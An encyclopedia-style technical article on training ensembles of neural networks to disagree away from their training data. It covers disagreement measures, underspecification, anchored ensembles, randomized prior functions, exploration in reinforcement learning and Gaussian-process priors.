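# Methods for making ensembles disagree away from their training data

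## Why can an ensemble agree where it has no data?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that learn the same task. Engineers usually average the members' outputs, because the average tends to have smaller errors than a typical member. They also look at how far apart the outputs are, and many treat this spread as a measure of uncertainty. They assume that the answer is probably safe if the members agree and that a person should check the case if they differ. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes using disagreement among five networks to flag ultrasound images that a computer should not classify without human review.

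The members of an ordinary ensemble can agree with high confidence and all be wrong on off-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. Researchers have therefore devised training methods that deliberately make members disagree on these inputs. Unlike disagreement that arises by chance, this induced disagreement is built in by the training method, so it may be unrelated to the members' errors.

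Most of this work starts from the deep ensemble, a set of neural networks that train separately on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed it as an easy way to estimate uncertainty. The paper used five networks by default and averaged the probabilities they gave each class. Every network trained on the whole training set. Bagging, an older method that gives each network a random resample with only about 63% of the distinct examples, made the results worse.

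In one experiment, researchers trained an ensemble on images of handwritten digits and tested it on images of letters. The averaged prediction became less certain as they added members, as it should on unfamiliar images. The members disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit and agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Uncertainty, priors and posteriors

When a coin's bias is unknown, heads and tails seem equally likely before the first toss. A thousand tosses will reveal the bias almost exactly, but not how the next toss will land. The uncertainty that the tosses removed is epistemic, meaning that it came from a lack of data. The uncertainty that remains is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the process itself.

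Bayesian statistics defines epistemic uncertainty exactly. The prior is how plausible each possible model is before the data arrive, and the posterior is how plausible it is afterwards. For a neural network, the posterior of a particular setting of the weights is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability that setting gives to the observed labels. A prediction averages over all settings, each in proportion to its posterior. If two settings give the training labels the same probability, the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors. A true posterior would therefore still include settings that disagree with each other wherever the data do not determine the prediction.

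Nobody can compute the average over the posterior exactly for a large network, so a deep ensemble is often used instead, without a guarantee that it will match that average. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) point out in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that each member climbs to some peak of the posterior, and nothing in the procedure stops several members from arriving at the same function. How much the members differ depends on their random starting points, the noise in the training steps and the number of peaks within reach. Kirsch (2024) found in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that this variety shrinks as networks grow wider.

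### Measuring disagreement

When the outputs are numbers, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance. Suppose three members predict 2, 3 and 4. Their mean is 3 and the deviations from it are −1, 0 and 1, so the variance, which is the average squared deviation, is 2/3.

When the outputs are classes, one way to measure disagreement is to take the share of member pairs that choose different labels. If three of five members label a picture "cow" and two label it "camel", six of the ten possible pairs differ, which gives a disagreement of 0.6. This measure ignores confidence, so a member that gives "cow" a probability of 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%.

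Mutual information uses the whole probabilities. It rests on entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. With two classes and a probability p for the first, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 for a certain prediction and about 0.69 for an even split. The mutual information of an ensemble is then

entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

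If two members each give "cow" a probability of 0.5, the averaged prediction and each member's prediction both have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. If one member instead gives "cow" 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 0.69, but each member's own entropy is only about 0.06, so the mutual information is about 0.64. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise treats members that all favour no class as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, and members that each confidently predict a different class as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) says that the epistemic term is large when members disagree and "when they agree, it vanishes".

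Other researchers sum the variances of the class probabilities. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) does this for forecasts of El Niño. For the two cases above, this measure is 0 and 0.48, out of a possible 0.5. None of these measures requires the correct answer, so a forecaster can compute them for a season that has not happened yet.

A deep ensemble captures only the part of the Bayesian mutual information that comes from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the shuffling. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) separated this part from the part due to changes in the data by retraining networks on randomly reweighted copies of the data. The seed part was the larger one in their classification experiments, which supports the method. However, their theory assumes that the true function lies within the model family and that enough data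 would single it out. Under those assumptions, the mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows. Real training sets often fail to single out one function, no matter how many examples of the same sort are added.

### Many rules fit, and training prefers the simplest

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on fresh data from the training source. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious, and early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both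 fit the early counts about equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infectious at once, and the second to a peak below 5%.

The same group trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ImageNet, the photographs they were trained for, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, average accuracy fell to 25.9%. Two copies chose different labels for 16.0% of the ImageNet images and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images. Changing only the seed therefore gives some warning of unfamiliar images, but it misses many errors. Two copies agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet images, and on average both could be right on at most 25.9%, so a typical pair agreed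 on the same wrong label for at least 23%. For a larger and much more accurate classifier in the same study, with 52.0% accuracy and 25.3% disagreement, the same calculation gives at least 22.7%.

Ensemble members can agree far from their training data because inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others, steers them towards the same function. Underspecification alone would not produce this agreement. If training drew at random from all the functions that fit the data, two members would seldom agree on an input far from the data, and their disagreement would reveal this without any special method.

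*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show sand. A network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, with green as cow and beige as camel, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

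This thought experiment has a basis in fact. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial image tagger for several photographs of cows. The tagger gave the label "cow" to a cow in a pasture with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top labels included water and seashore but no animal. In the paper's main experiment, which used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, a classifier's error rate was 19% at the camera sites that had supplied its training pictures and 41% at new sites in the same region with a similar mix of species.

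The animal's shape also predicts the label, so we still need to explain why every member would rely on the landscape. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the tendency of standard training to find simple functions first, and perhaps stop there. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. Then they built images with one easy half and one hard half. Images in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and images in the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to tell the classes apart, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy with the vehicles alone.

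Four different network designs all learned only the digits. Randomly swapping the vehicles among the test images left the outputs essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits left outputs that carried no information about the class. The networks used only the simple feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. On artificial data where the simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%, they ended near 95%. Combining independently trained networks did not help, because the ensemble still ignored every complex feature.

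Shah and colleagues made these data sets for the purpose, and only conjectured that the same mechanism explains failures on natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with a single hidden layer. In practice the bias is not always so complete. D'Amour and colleagues trained language models to score how similar two sentences are, and measured how closely each model's scores followed the actual share of women in various professions. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among models that differed only in their seeds, so in this case chance did make members rely on a shortcut to different degrees.

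When the bias is strong, the members agree on the wrong label for the cow in the desert. Suppose that five members have all learned the landscape rule and give "camel" probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. All five predict the same label, and the mutual information is about 0.001. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) observes that one labelled photograph of a cow on sand would separate the landscape rule from the animal rule, but the training set has none. More members of the same kind would only add copies of the landscape rule.

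### What the spread says about error

For squared error, the relation between disagreement and error is exact. Krogh and Vedelsby published it in 1994, and Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, restate it for an ensemble that takes the plain average of its members:

squared error of the ensemble = average squared error of the members − variance of the members.

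*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves in a few lines that the squared error of an ensemble's mean prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. If f is one member's prediction, m is the mean prediction and y is the truth, then y − f equals (y − m) − (f − m). Squaring this and averaging over the members gives (y − m)², plus the variance, minus twice (y − m) times the average of (f − m). That average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out, so subtracting the variance from both sides gives the identity.

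The table applies it to the predictions 2, 3 and 4, and then to the same predictions pushed apart to 0, 3 and 6.

| Predictions | Truth | Members' squared errors | Their average | Variance | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 64, 49, 36 | 49 2/3 | 2/3 | 49 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 3 | 9, 0, 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 10 | 100, 49, 16 | 55 | 6 | 49 |

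The first two rows have the same variance, yet the ensemble is exactly right in one and off by 7 in the other. The variance depends only on the differences between the members' predictions, and an error that all members share cancels out of those differences. Disagreement therefore cannot reveal a shared error, and neither can any other measure computed only from the same outputs.

People often conclude from the identity that disagreement makes ensembles better, which is true if the members' average error stays fixed. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses the identity this way to explain the gain from averaging several AI forecasts of yes-or-no events. In the last two rows, however, the members' average error rises by 5 1/3, exactly as much as the variance, so the ensemble's error does not change. Wood and colleagues therefore warn against maximising diversity and treat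 it as one side of a trade-off. They extend the identity to several other measures of error, provided the members are combined in a matching way. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar split for any strictly convex loss. For a plain count of wrong labels, the effect of disagreement depends on what the correct labels are.

The last two rows have the same member outputs, with a variance of 6. That variance would be a useful warning if the truth is 10 and a false alarm if the truth is 3. Induced disagreement is therefore useful only if a method creates it mainly on inputs where the members would otherwise share an error.

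Three families of methods make ensemble members disagree away from their training data. Random priors tie each member to its own randomly drawn weights or function, and training corrects the effect of that draw near the data but leaves it in place elsewhere. Repulsion, the approach of D'Angelo and Fortuin, adds a term to training that pushes members apart in their weights or outputs. Training on unlabelled data, the approach of Lee and colleagues, makes members fit the labelled examples while giving different answers on a second, unlabelled set of inputs.

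## How do random priors keep members apart?

Training examples correct a weight only if it affects the network's outputs on those examples. The other weights are free, and the rest of the training method determines their values. Free weights can strongly affect the outputs on off-distribution inputs, so how much the members disagree there depends largely on the values their free weights have after training.

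Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of every weight, to stop a network from fitting the noise in its data. In every member, the penalty moves the weights that the data don't determine to zero, so the members end up with the same values for those weights. Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, describe this as a dilemma, since an ensemble risks overfitting without the penalty but has too little diversity where there are no data with it.

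Leaving out the penalty does not reliably keep members apart either. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks on eleven points between −1 and 1, with a label of 5 at the last point and 0 at the others. The members of an ordinary ensemble fitted every point and made almost identical predictions everywhere, even outside that range. Bagging, also called bootstrapping, produced a wide spread of predictions to the right of the last point but almost none to the left, where every resample contained only zeros. This matters in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. If the program has only received rewards of zero, resampling its experience cannot provide evidence that an untried action might bring a larger one.

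Both groups solve the problem by giving each member its own random draw from a prior.

### Anchored ensembles

Pearce's group changed the target of weight decay. In 2018 they pulled each member towards its own starting weights instead of towards zero. In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2020), they pulled it towards a separate set of random values, its anchor. When the outputs are numbers, each member minimises

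(1/N) × [ Σ (label − prediction)² + Σ (σ²/s²) × (weight − anchor)² ].

The first sum runs over the N training examples and the second over the weights. The label noise has variance σ² and each weight's prior has variance s², so the pull is stronger when the labels are noisier or the prior is narrower. For classification, cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) replaces the squared error, and 1/(2s²) replaces σ²/s².

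The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a normal prior for the weights and, for numerical outputs, estimate σ².
2. Draw an anchor for each member from the prior and keep it fixed.
3. Draw each member's starting weights separately from its anchor.
4. Train every member on the whole data set with the loss above.
5. Average the predictions. For numerical outputs, use the variance of the members' predictions as the epistemic uncertainty and add σ² to get the total.

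Pearce and colleagues used five to ten members in their main experiments. Describing the posterior over all the weights would take far more members, but they only had to estimate the spread of a few outputs.

### Randomized prior functions

In the method of Osband and colleagues, each member is the sum of two networks. The first, the prior function p, has random weights that stay fixed. The second, f, is trained as usual, except that the loss compares the label with f + p. On the training examples, f learns the difference between the label and p, which cancels the random part. Far from the data, f has no examples from which to learn that correction, so the random values of p remain in the prediction, plus whatever f outputs there.

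For numerical outputs, the loss in their theoretical analysis is

Σ (noisy label − p(x) − f(x))² + (σ²/s²) × Σ (weight of f)².

The noisy label is the original label plus a random number with variance σ², drawn afresh for each member. Each member therefore trains on an imitation of the labels that different noise might have produced.

The algorithm for neural networks goes through these steps for each member:

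1. Draw starting weights for f.
2. Perturb the data, either by adding noise to the labels or by bootstrapping.
3. Draw a prior function p and freeze it.
4. Train f until f + p fits the perturbed data.
5. Keep the sum f + p as the finished member.

This version has no penalty on the weights of f. It relies on ordinary training to keep f from changing more than the data require.

### Why the two coincide in a linear model

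In a linear model, the prediction is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, written x·θ. Suppose that the prior function has fixed weights a and the trainable part has weights w. The member then predicts

x·a + x·w = x·(a + w).

Now call the total θ, so that θ = a + w and w = θ − a. Substituting this into the loss for randomized prior functions gives

Σ (noisy label − x·θ)² + (σ²/s²) × Σ (θ − a)².

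This is the anchored loss with anchor a, except for the noise on the labels and the factor 1/N, which does not change where the minimum is. In a linear model, anchoring the weights and adding a random function are therefore the same method if both use the same labels.

Osband and colleagues prove a stronger result in Lemma 3. It assumes that the true labels come from a linear model with normal noise of variance σ², and that the weights have a normal prior with variance s². If a member draws its anchor from the prior and adds fresh noise of variance σ² to every label, its trained weights are an exact sample from the posterior. This holds for either form of the loss. Because the members are independent samples, the variance of their predictions on any input estimates the posterior variance at that input.

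The proof compares means and variances. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per example, and let ỹ be the list of noisy labels. The loss has its minimum at

θ = P⁻¹ (Xᵀỹ/σ² + a/s²), where P = XᵀX/σ² + I/s².

The matrix P is the inverse of the posterior covariance. Replacing ỹ and a with their averages gives the posterior mean. The label noise contributes XᵀX/σ² to the covariance of the bracket, and the random anchor contributes I/s². These add up to P, so the covariance of θ is P⁻¹PP⁻¹, which equals P⁻¹. If a method leaves out either source of randomness, one of the two terms is missing and the members spread too little.

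The idea is older than its use in neural networks. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) calls it "sample-then-optimise" and credits Papandreou and Yuille (2010). In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) trace related ideas to astrophysics. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that a direct formula gives the same samples by correcting a prior draw with the data. However, the computation this formula requires grows with the cube of the number of observations multiplied by the number of outputs, whereas ordinary training can reach the same sample gradually.

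### An example with two weights

Suppose a linear model has two weights, each with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and the label noise also has a variance of 1. The training data are four observations, all with inputs (1, 0), so they involve only the first weight. Their labels are 2, 3, 2 and 3, which sum to 10.

The inverse of the posterior variance is 4 + 1 = 5 for the first weight and 0 + 1 = 1 for the second. The first weight therefore has an exact posterior variance of 0.2 and a posterior mean of 10/5 = 2, and the second has a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.

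An anchored member trained on the original labels ends with a first weight of (10 + its first anchor value)/5 and a second weight equal to its second anchor value. If one member has the anchor (0.5, −1.2) and another has (−1, 0.8), their trained weights are (2.1, −1.2) and (1.8, 0.8). Their first weights are close because the data outweigh the anchor four to one, but their second weights differ as much as their anchors do. Randomized prior functions give the same result. If the prior function has weights (0.5, −1.2), the trainable part learns (1.6, 0), and the sum is again (2.1, −1.2).

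Across many members, the first anchor has a variance of 1. Training divides the anchor by 5, so the first weight has a variance of 1/25, or 0.04, which is a fifth of the correct 0.2. Adding noise to the four labels adds the missing 4/25, or 0.16.

| Method | Variance of first weight | Variance of second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.2 | 1 |
| Anchoring, original labels | 0.04 | 1 |
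| Anchoring, noisy labels | 0.2 | 1 |
| Pull towards zero, original labels | 0 | 0 |
| Pull towards zero, noisy labels | 0.16 | 0 |

In the last two rows, ordinary weight decay drives every member's second weight to exactly zero, so all the members predict 0 on an input of (0, 1), even though no observation has involved that input. Label noise cannot make them disagree there, because none of the labels depends on the second weight.

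Suppose the true second weight is 5. The correct answer for the input (0, 1) is then 5, but the members' predictions scatter around 0 with a variance of 1, so the average of a large ensemble has a squared error of about 25. If the true weight were 0, the variance would still be 1, but the squared error would be about 0. The four observations are the same in both cases, so no method could use them to tell the cases apart.

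The spread of 1 is correct only on average. Over many such problems, with the true second weight drawn from the prior each time, the squared error of the posterior mean would average 1. A true weight of 5 lies five standard deviations from the prior mean, so it was almost impossible under the prior. The spread on an input like this reflects the prior's uncertainty, so it is only as good a guide to error as the prior itself.

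### What anchoring gets right without label noise

The algorithm of Pearce and colleagues adds no noise to the labels. This is convenient for classification, because one cannot add a small random number to a label such as "cow". But without the noise, Lemma 3 does not apply to the method, so they work out how far the members' distribution differs from the posterior. Most of their results assume that the prior is normal and that the probability of the data, as a function of the weights, also has a normal shape.

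Σprior and Σpost are the covariances of the weights before and after the data, and Σlike is the covariance that the data alone imply. They satisfy Σpost⁻¹ = Σprior⁻¹ + Σlike⁻¹. A trained member's weights equal a constant plus Σpost Σprior⁻¹ times its anchor, so if the anchors average to the prior mean, the members average exactly to the posterior mean.

Their Theorem 1 gives the anchor covariance that would make the spread exact as well:

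Σprior + Σprior Σlike⁻¹ Σprior.

In the two-weight example, the anchors would need variances of 1 + 4 = 5 and 1 + 0 = 1. Training turns the first into 5/25, which is the correct 0.2. The extra 4 does the job of the label noise, and *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* uses the same freedom to move that noise out of the data term and into the penalty. But the required covariance depends on Σlike, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network. Pearce's group therefore draws the anchors from the prior itself, and the members' covariance becomes

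Σpost Σprior⁻¹ Σpost.

The formula above follows the derivation in the paper's appendix. The main text misprints it with an extra inverse on the first factor. For the first weight in the example, the appendix formula gives 0.2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.04, which matches the table. The misprinted version would give 1, as if the four observations had no effect on the members.

When the prior variance is 1 and the weights do not interact, the formula simply squares the posterior variance. Data can only shrink a variance in this setting, so the posterior variance lies between 0 and 1, and squaring makes it smaller unless it is exactly 0 or 1. The paper's other results follow the same pattern:

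- **The variance is generally too small.** The shortfall is Σpost Σlike⁻¹ Σpost. For the first weight this is 0.2 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.16, exactly the amount that label noise supplied.
- **Weights that the data do not involve come out exactly right.** Their posterior variance equals their prior variance, like that of the second weight. This result, Theorem 3, does not need the normal shape.
- **Perfectly correlated weights also come out right.** Suppose that the data fix the difference between two weights exactly but say nothing about their sum. The variance is then 0 in one direction and unchanged in the other, and squaring alters neither. This is a case of Theorem 4.
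- **Partial correlations come out too strong.** Squaring shrinks small variances by a larger factor than large ones, which stretches the distribution along its longest direction. In a three-weight example in the appendix, one correlation rises from 0.317 to 0.585. The authors proved this effect, Theorem 2, only for two weights with equal prior variances.

The shortfall is proportionally worst where data are plentiful. With 99 observations of the first weight instead of four, the posterior variance would be 0.01 and the anchored variance 0.0001. This matters little for an ensemble meant to disagree away from its data, since it still has the full prior spread in directions the data don't constrain. Intermediate cases are a bigger problem. If the data have halved a weight's variance from 1 to 0.5, the anchored members have a variance of only 0.25, so they seem more certain than they should.

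Whether these results carry over to neural networks depends on how many of a network's weights resemble the two exact cases. Pearce and colleagues give examples of both. In pictures of handwritten digits, some corner pixels are black in every training image, so the weights attached to them never affect the fit. Many hidden units also output zero across the range of the data, so their outgoing weights don't affect the fit either. The outgoing weights of two hidden units are perfectly correlated when both units switch on between the same two data points, because a change in one weight can then exactly cancel a change in the other.

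The examples make it plausible that anchoring approximates Bayesian inference well, but they don't prove it. The probability of the data can have many separate peaks in a network's weight space, while the theory describes only one. The 2018 paper by Pearce and colleagues claimed that anchoring performs full Bayesian inference, but the 2020 paper calls it only approximately Bayesian.

### Why they part ways in deep networks

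The substitution that made the two methods identical relied on x·a + x·w being equal to x·(a + w), a property that neural networks do not have. For example, given an input of 1, a unit that outputs max(0, weight × input) gives 1 if its weight is 1 and 0 if its weight is −1. These outputs sum to 1, but a single unit with the summed weight of 0 outputs 0. Adding a random network to a member is therefore different from pulling the member's weights towards that network's weights, and Lemma 3 no longer guarantees an exact posterior sample from either method.

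In the reinforcement learning tests of Osband and colleagues, prior functions worked much better than anchored weights. One reason they suggest is that anchoring acts on the weights, and a network may have a huge number of weights but only a few outputs. Very different weights can then produce nearly the same outputs, so members with distant anchors may still agree. A prior function adds the randomness directly to the outputs.

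The second reason is that a separate prior function lets engineers choose the starting weights and the prior separately. The scale of the starting weights affects how well a network trains and generalises, so engineers choose it with those aims in mind. If the starting weights also serve as the anchor, they also determine the prior, and a scale that works well for training and generalisation may not suit the prior.

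Even in the two-weight example, starting weights can act as an unplanned prior. If a member trains by gradient descent without any penalty, its second weight stays at its starting value because no observation affects it. The same thing happens in the practical algorithm for prior functions, which drops the penalty of Lemma 3. If the starting weights and the prior function's weights both have variance 1, the second weight of the sum has variance 2 instead of the correct 1, and the first has variance 0.25 instead of 0.2.

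Researchers disagree about whether an anchored network should start at its anchor, the random weights that training pulls it toward. Pearce and colleagues got better results when they drew the starting weights separately from the anchors. Bobby He and colleagues use each network's starting weights as its anchor, which avoids storing a second set of weights. This also suits their theory, which treats a very wide network as a linear model, an approximation that is accurate only while the weights stay close to where they began.

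He et al. show that Lemma 3 does not hold for such wide networks, even though they train almost like linear models. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, so an exact posterior sample would need a random starting function with enough variation to match all the layers. Before training, a wide network's function has only the last layer's variation. As a result, members trained with label noise and random priors have the correct average but generally spread less than the posterior.

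The remedy is to add one more fixed random function to each member. Constructing it requires a fresh set of random weights, with those of the last layer set to zero. The function is a first-order approximation of how much the network's output at each input would change if its starting weights shifted by these amounts. Adding it supplies exactly the missing variation. The proof assumes squared error and infinitely wide networks, so the result is again approximate for real networks.

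### Choosing the prior

Particle physicists use anchoring to deal with gaps in their measurements. Mezrag, Sznajder and Wagner (2026), in *Extraction of DVCS amplitudes off the nucleon*, fit networks to measurements that are dense in some conditions and sparse in others, from experiments in which an electron scatters off a proton or neutron and a photon comes out. They reject ordinary weight decay because it gives unreliably small uncertainties where there are no data. Instead, they fit one network-based model to the original data and 100 more to copies with random noise added, and pull each towards its own random anchor. Lemma 3 requires this combination of added noise and random anchors, which they apply to nonlinear models.

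In the lemma, the ratio σ²/s² sets how strongly each model is pulled towards its random anchor. Mezrag and colleagues instead chose this strength by trial on simulated data, looking for a value that kept the ensemble diverse without worsening the fit. They settled on 0.01 for a model with no physical assumptions and 0.1 for one with some physics built in.

Whoever sets the distribution of the anchors also chooses the spread away from the data, and a good fit does not show that this choice is right. In the two-weight example, a pull of any strength above zero leaves the second weight exactly at its anchor. Its variance is therefore 1 if the anchors have a variance of 1, and 100 if they have a variance of 100, and the fit to the four observations is the same in both cases.

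That choice is hard to make weight by weight, because people usually have some idea of which functions are plausible, but not which weights. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024) samples functions from a distribution, or from a simplified physical model with random settings, and fits a network to each. The fitted weights are then used to set the mean and variance of the prior over weights. Functions that varied more freely from point to point led to weights with a larger variance, and hence to a weaker pull. Prior functions could include such knowledge more directly, since p can be any function, but Osband and colleagues left that to future work and used randomly drawn networks.

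## Does disagreement from random priors say anything about the task?

In a linear model with normal noise of known variance, the labels have no effect on how much the members disagree. If the four labels in the two-weight example were 20, 30, 20 and 30 instead of 2, 3, 2 and 3, the posterior mean of the first weight would be 20 instead of 2, but the posterior variances would still be 0.2 and 1. These variances depend only on the inputs, the assumed noise and the prior. If no training input involves a weight, its variance depends only on the prior.

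The spread can therefore show that the training data did not cover an input, but not whether the average prediction there is right. This is enough for a program that is choosing what to try next, which can use quite arbitrary disagreement because it will observe the actual result of whatever it tries. But an engineer who wants to know how far off a prediction might be needs a spread of roughly the right size, which requires a prior that suits the problem.

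### Exploration needs only one optimistic member

Osband and colleagues tested random priors on problems where a program must look for a reward it has never received. In their chain problems, the program starts in the top left corner of a square grid with N rows and drops one row at each step while moving left or right. Each move right subtracts 0.01/N from the total reward, and moves left subtract nothing. A reward of 1 is available only at the right-hand edge, so the best possible total is 0.99, which comes from moving right every time. Every other sequence gives a total of zero or slightly less. Which of the two actions moves the program right varies at random from cell to cell, so repeating one action does not solve the problem. A program that explores by acting at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts, called episodes, to find the reward.

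Each of 20 members estimated how much reward would follow each action. At the start of each episode, the program picked one member at random and took that member's highest-rated actions until the episode ended. The researchers compared three versions of the ensemble: one without a prior, one that pulled each member's weights towards their starting values, and one that added a fixed random network to each member. They ran chains with N from 5 to 60 for up to 500,000 episodes, with five random seeds.

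All three versions sometimes did much better than acting at random, but only the added prior functions worked on long chains. With them, learning time grew roughly with N³. From N = 30 to N = 60, N³ grows eightfold, while 2ᴺ grows about a billionfold. Pulling the weights toward anchors gave little or no benefit at any strength, but the anchors in this test were the starting weights. Pearce's group got better results with separate anchors, so the comparison may somewhat understate the benefit of anchoring.

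Exploration only requires that some member overrate each new cell. The prior functions do not need to contain a good plan, and a random network almost never would. If each of the 20 members independently has a 10% chance of overrating a particular cell, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. When the program picks that member, it heads for the cell, even if the cell is many steps away, and records the reward it finds there. If the estimate was too high, training corrects it after a few wasted episodes.

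This is a much weaker requirement than calibrated error. If one member in 20 makes a wildly different prediction for an input, that is useful for exploration, but for a deployed classifier it may be a false alarm. The classifier also isn't corrected afterwards unless someone labels the input.

The second test was a version of cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart balances a pole. The pole starts out hanging down, and the program earns a reward only while the pole is upright, nearly still and centred. It loses 0.1 for moving the cart. Only the ensemble with prior functions learned to do this well. The same ensemble without a prior, a single network that sometimes acted at random, and D4PG, then a leading method for continuous control, never earned a positive reward. The third test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which even an ideal player can go hundreds of steps between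 rewards. The prior again made a large difference, although the results are averages over only three seeds.

On cartpole, programs with small prior functions soon settled on keeping the cart still, which earns zero reward, while those with large ones took longer to train away the random part. An engineer can choose a good size by checking how much reward the program earns, but there is no comparable score for a classifier's behaviour on unlabelled inputs.

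Random priors also help search for the best value of an unknown function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. *Pseudo-Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses them instead of a bootstrap because a bootstrap measures the effect of random variation in the data, and these evaluations contain no noise. The spread from the random priors is high in regions with few evaluations. The paper proves a property of this spread, and the distance to the nearest evaluated point satisfies a stricter form of the same property. That distance can guide exploration even though it does not depend on the values found so far.

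Anchoring did poorly in a different kind of reinforcement learning, where a program plans using a model that predicts what each action will do. In *Which Model to Trust*, Arcieri, Wölfle and Chatzi (2021) compared five types of model on six control tasks, with five seeds each. Each ensemble had five networks, and the programs using ensembles explored by choosing the actions whose outcomes were most uncertain. On one balancing task, an ordinary ensemble scored −81 on average, a single network −280 and an anchored ensemble −290 (higher is better). On two other pendulum tasks, the anchored ensemble scored slightly better than a single network but worse than an ordinary ensemble. Arcieri's group concluded that anchoring did not generally beat a single network.

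This does not contradict the chain results. The planner in these tasks knew the reward function, which gives a score at every step, so the program never had to search for a rare reward. Success depended mostly on how accurately the model predicted the next state. The extra disagreement from anchoring does not by itself improve accuracy, and the pull on the weights may have made the fit worse.

### The prior determines what counts as unfamiliar

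To study a prior without the approximations of training, researchers use Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, so a large kernel value means that learning the function at one input reveals much about the other. After training, the variance at a new input x is

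k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x),

where X stands for the training inputs, K holds the kernel values between them, and σ² is the noise variance. As in the linear model, the labels do not appear.

The squared exponential, a common kernel, is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a chosen length scale. With this kernel, a single training input, no noise and a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance at distance d from the training input is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²). This is 0 at the training input, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ, so it works well for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

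Suppose instead that the prior contains only straight lines through the origin. One noise-free observation at x = 1 fixes the slope, so the variance is 0 everywhere, even at x = 1,000. The first prior, by contrast, gives high variance far from the data. Both cases use the same data and exact Bayesian inference, so this difference comes from the prior.

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) use this kind of reasoning against the common belief that a Bayesian network naturally recognises unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a model with only two possible functions, which differ at every input. Data from a small region are enough to identify the correct function, which removes all epistemic uncertainty both inside and outside the region. Disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs only if the functions that remain plausible agree near the data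 and differ away from it, and Bayes' rule does not guarantee this.

Real networks can represent far more than two functions, so D'Angelo and Henning also studied the priors that networks produce. As its layers grow infinitely wide, a network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture. They computed exact posteriors on a small data set with two clusters of points. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not follow the location of the data. They found consistent results in networks of ordinary width, whose weights they sampled with a slow but accurate method.

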